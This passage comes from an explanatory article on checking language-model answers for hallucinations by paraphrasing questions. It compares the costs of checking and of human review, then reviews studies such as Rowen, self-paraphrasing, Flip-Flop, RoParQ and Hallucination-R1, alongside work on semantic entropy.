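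Paraphrasing every question without resampling would take only 16,000 calls. At these call counts, staging takes fewer calls than paraphrasing alone only if resampling flags more than 62.5% of answers (10/16). The models in *HACK* gave mixed answers to about 5% of questions or fewer, so resampling would have flagged very few of their answers. Staging makes more sense for someone who already resamples and wants to catch some of the errors it misses.

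Many wrong answers get past the check. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to which instruction-tuned models had assigned an average token probability of at least 0.95. When they drew ten new samples for each question at temperature 0.7, 68.4% of the errors came back as the same false answer.

Sending the paraphrases one at a time and stopping at the first contradiction also saves calls. If a fifth of answers are wrong, and each paraphrase contradicts a wrong answer 40% of the time and a right one 10% of the time, the average check needs 3.7 paraphrases instead of five. The saving is modest because most answers are right, and right answers usually go through all five paraphrases.

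### Abstaining or asking a person

The simplest use of the result is to withhold a flagged answer or refer it to a person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a mistake. Take the earlier example in which a checker flagged 240 of 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, and missed 80 errors among the other 760. If a reviewer always finds the right answer, these are the total costs, measured in reviews and leaving out the check itself:

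| Cost of one wrong answer | Review nothing | Review flagged answers | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 reviews | 300 | 360 | 1,000 |
| 5 reviews | 1,000 | 640 | 1,000 |
| 20 reviews | 4,000 | 1,840 | 1,000 |

Here the check is useful only if a wrong answer costs between 2 and about 9.5 times as much as a review. Below that range, reviewing flagged answers costs more than the errors it prevents. Above it, unflagged answers need review too, so an answer about something like a drug dose should be reviewed even if it passes the check. The same arithmetic applies to abstaining, with the cost of giving no answer in place of the cost of a review.

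### Looking the answer up

Instead of calling a person, a system can search for documents. Searching for every question is wasteful and can introduce errors when the documents are irrelevant. In *Rowen*, the method that Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, disagreement triggers the search:

1. ChatGPT reasons step by step and gives a short answer.
2. It writes six paraphrases of the question at temperature 1 and answers each one at temperature 0.
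3. It translates the paraphrases into Chinese and answers them again. A second model, Qwen-Max, also answers the English versions.
4. A judge compares each English answer from ChatGPT with the Chinese answer to the same paraphrase, and with Qwen-Max's answer. The share of matching pairs gives one score for languages and one for models. The full method adds the two, with an adjustable weight on the second.
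5. If the score is below a threshold, the system searches the web and ChatGPT revises its answer using the results. Otherwise the first answer stands.

The best thresholds were 0.6 for the language score alone and 0.8 for the model score alone. With six paraphrases, it takes three mismatched pairs to trigger a search under the language score and two under the model score.

Rowen writes paraphrases but doesn't use disagreement between them. If three paraphrases get "Sydney" in both languages and three get "Canberra" in both, the two answers to each paraphrase match, so the language score is a perfect 1. The score also leaves out the first answer. Rowen's results are therefore evidence for using disagreement to trigger a search, but not for paraphrasing itself.

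Ding and colleagues also tried other detectors as the trigger. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that a trained grading model judged truthful:

| Trigger | TruthfulQA score | Questions searched | StrategyQA accuracy | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain ChatGPT) | 47.9 | – | 61.4% | – |
| SAC3, paraphrases only | 51.0 | 24.5% | 65.5% | 24.0% |
| SAC3, all checks | 52.2 | 20.8% | 67.0% | 24.5% |
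| SelfCheckGPT, combined versions | 53.1 | 51.3% | 69.5% | 30.0% |
| Rowen, both scores | 59.3 | 23.0% | 75.6% | 20.0% |

With a similar number of searches, Rowen did much better than SAC3's paraphrase check. The language score alone reached 57.4 on TruthfulQA with Chinese, but only 50.6 with German, which is closer to English.

Ding and colleagues' headline gain of 16.74% on TruthfulQA is relative to a method in which several copies of a model debate. The strongest baseline in their results is LUQ, a resampling method that scores 55.1, and the gain over it is 4.3 points. They also tuned the thresholds on TruthfulQA itself, which inflates the result.

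Searching probably doesn't account for all of Rowen's improvement over plain ChatGPT. On StrategyQA, Rowen ran searches for 20% of the questions and scored 14.2 points higher. If searching alone produced that gain, at least 71% of those searches must have turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of the gain probably came from the step-by-step reasoning behind the first answer, which the comparison doesn't score separately.

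Ding and colleagues report eight model calls per TruthfulQA question for the full method. That is hard to believe, because six paraphrases with separate answers, translations and comparisons need nearly forty calls. The figure makes sense if it counts each batch of parallel calls as one.

### Using paraphrases to improve the answer

Faghih and colleagues use paraphrases to improve an answer rather than to check it. In their method, self-paraphrasing, they instruct the model in a single prompt to write several paraphrases, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give one final answer. The model never answers the paraphrases separately, so there are no answers to vote on or compare for disagreement. Writing the paraphrases in a separate step made no meaningful difference.

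They tested it on part of SimpleQA. Each cell shows the result with the ordinary prompt and then with self-paraphrasing. The last column, which follows from the others, is the share of attempted answers that were correct:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
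| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

With self-paraphrasing, six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues describe as an improvement, but most of the six mainly guessed more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7. Only GPT-4.1 clearly benefited, with 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o instead declined to answer more often. Self-paraphrasing therefore made most of these models worse for anyone who minds a wrong answer more than no answer.

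### Training a model to answer paraphrases alike

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to every wording. This could spread right answers to wordings that used to get wrong ones. It could also make wrong answers uniform, which would leave a paraphrase check with nothing to find. Both can happen at once, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Before training | After training |
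|---|---|---|
| Right in every wording | 700 | 830 |
| Wrong in every wording | 100 | 170 |
| Mixed | 200 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the original wording | 81% | 83% |
| Stable answers that are wrong | 12.5% | 17% |

The model has become more accurate, but a stable answer is now more likely to be wrong.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that could do this. The model answers each training question in several prompt formats. If more than half of the answers agree, training pushes every format towards that answer, without checking whether it is correct. For example, if the model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital in four of six formats, it is trained to do so in all six. Across 11 datasets, agreement rose by 11.62% on average and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 8.94%, so the majority answer was evidently right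 often enough to help. Agreement also improved on formats left out of training, so a checker may not be able to recover the signal by writing new formats.

*RoParQ*, by Choi (2025), trains with correct answers instead. The model learns to restate a question, paraphrase it, check that the paraphrase leads to the same option, and only then answer. The test questions come from four multiple-choice benchmarks, each in three wordings with the options in eight different orders. Choi computes the accuracy for each wording, takes the standard deviation across the three, averages it over questions and reports the negative base-2 logarithm. The table converts the scores back to the average standard deviation, so lower means more consistent:

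| Model | General knowledge, accuracy | Spread | Mathematics, accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.220 → 0.162 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.158 → 0.138 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.139 → 0.132 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.045 → 0.035 |

On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost more than five points of accuracy. This could happen if its errors were uniform, because a question the model always gets wrong has a spread of zero, just like one it always gets right. Mistral became less consistent on mathematics.

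Llama's gains in consistency may also be inflated, because Choi kept only questions on which the original Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent across wordings. Almost any change to that model would make it look more consistent on those questions. This selection doesn't favor Mistral or Qwen, and their gains on general knowledge were smaller.

*Hallucination-R1* takes its training data from its own paraphraser, which is trained in two stages. The first stage gives higher rewards for wordings that differ from the paraphraser's other attempts. The second gives a reward only if the paraphrase leads the answering model to give a wrong or imprecise answer to a question it had answered correctly. The resulting paraphrases can also cause errors in much stronger models. GPT-5 got at least one of five paraphrases wrong for 14.6% to 26.0% of the questions it had answered correctly, depending on the question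 set.

Some of those failures may come from bad paraphrases. On TruthfulQA, the automatic judge accepted 87.5% of single paraphrases, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. GPT-5's error rate on single paraphrases there was only 6.2%, so a few faulty paraphrases could explain much of it. A paraphraser that learns to turn right answers into wrong ones would also raise too many false alarms if used to check answers.

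The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on these paraphrases, paired with correct answers, and tested it on eight new paraphrases per question. These are the results when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test paraphrases. The mixed and never-right rows follow from the published figures:

| | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right on every paraphrase | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
| Mixed | 36.3% → 17.6% | 20.4% → 13.9% |
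| Never right | 58.0% → 64.0% | 73.5% → 75.5% |

After training, both question sets had a smaller share of mixed questions, which the model got right in some wordings but not in others. About two-thirds of the drop was matched by a rise in questions that the model always got right, and about a third by a rise in questions that it never got right. So training mostly spread right answers to more wordings, but it also removed some that the model could give before. The experiment didn't measure whether the wrong answers to a question became identical. If they still differ, a checker can still detect them.

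No study appears to have measured how well a paraphrase check detects errors before and after training for consistency. The closest evidence concerns resampling. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned ones. Tuning also weakened resampling for the chat version of Llama 2 in Cox and colleagues' tests, though it was not aimed at consistency in either study.

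Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, instead trained models to prefer a varied set of answers to a repetitive one. For each question, they used several correct answers with the same meaning but different wording. After training, when the model was wrong, its sampled answers tended to differ in meaning as well as wording. Over three models and three question sets, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.712 to 0.761. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.736, so only about half of the gain came from training for variety.

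Their models were already instruction-tuned at the start, and Mistral 7B scored 0.745 on TriviaQA before any further training. This suggests that the 0.51 from Huang and colleagues, who say they selected their samples for confident errors, doesn't apply to all answers. A test limited to confident answers would be much harder for semantic entropy.
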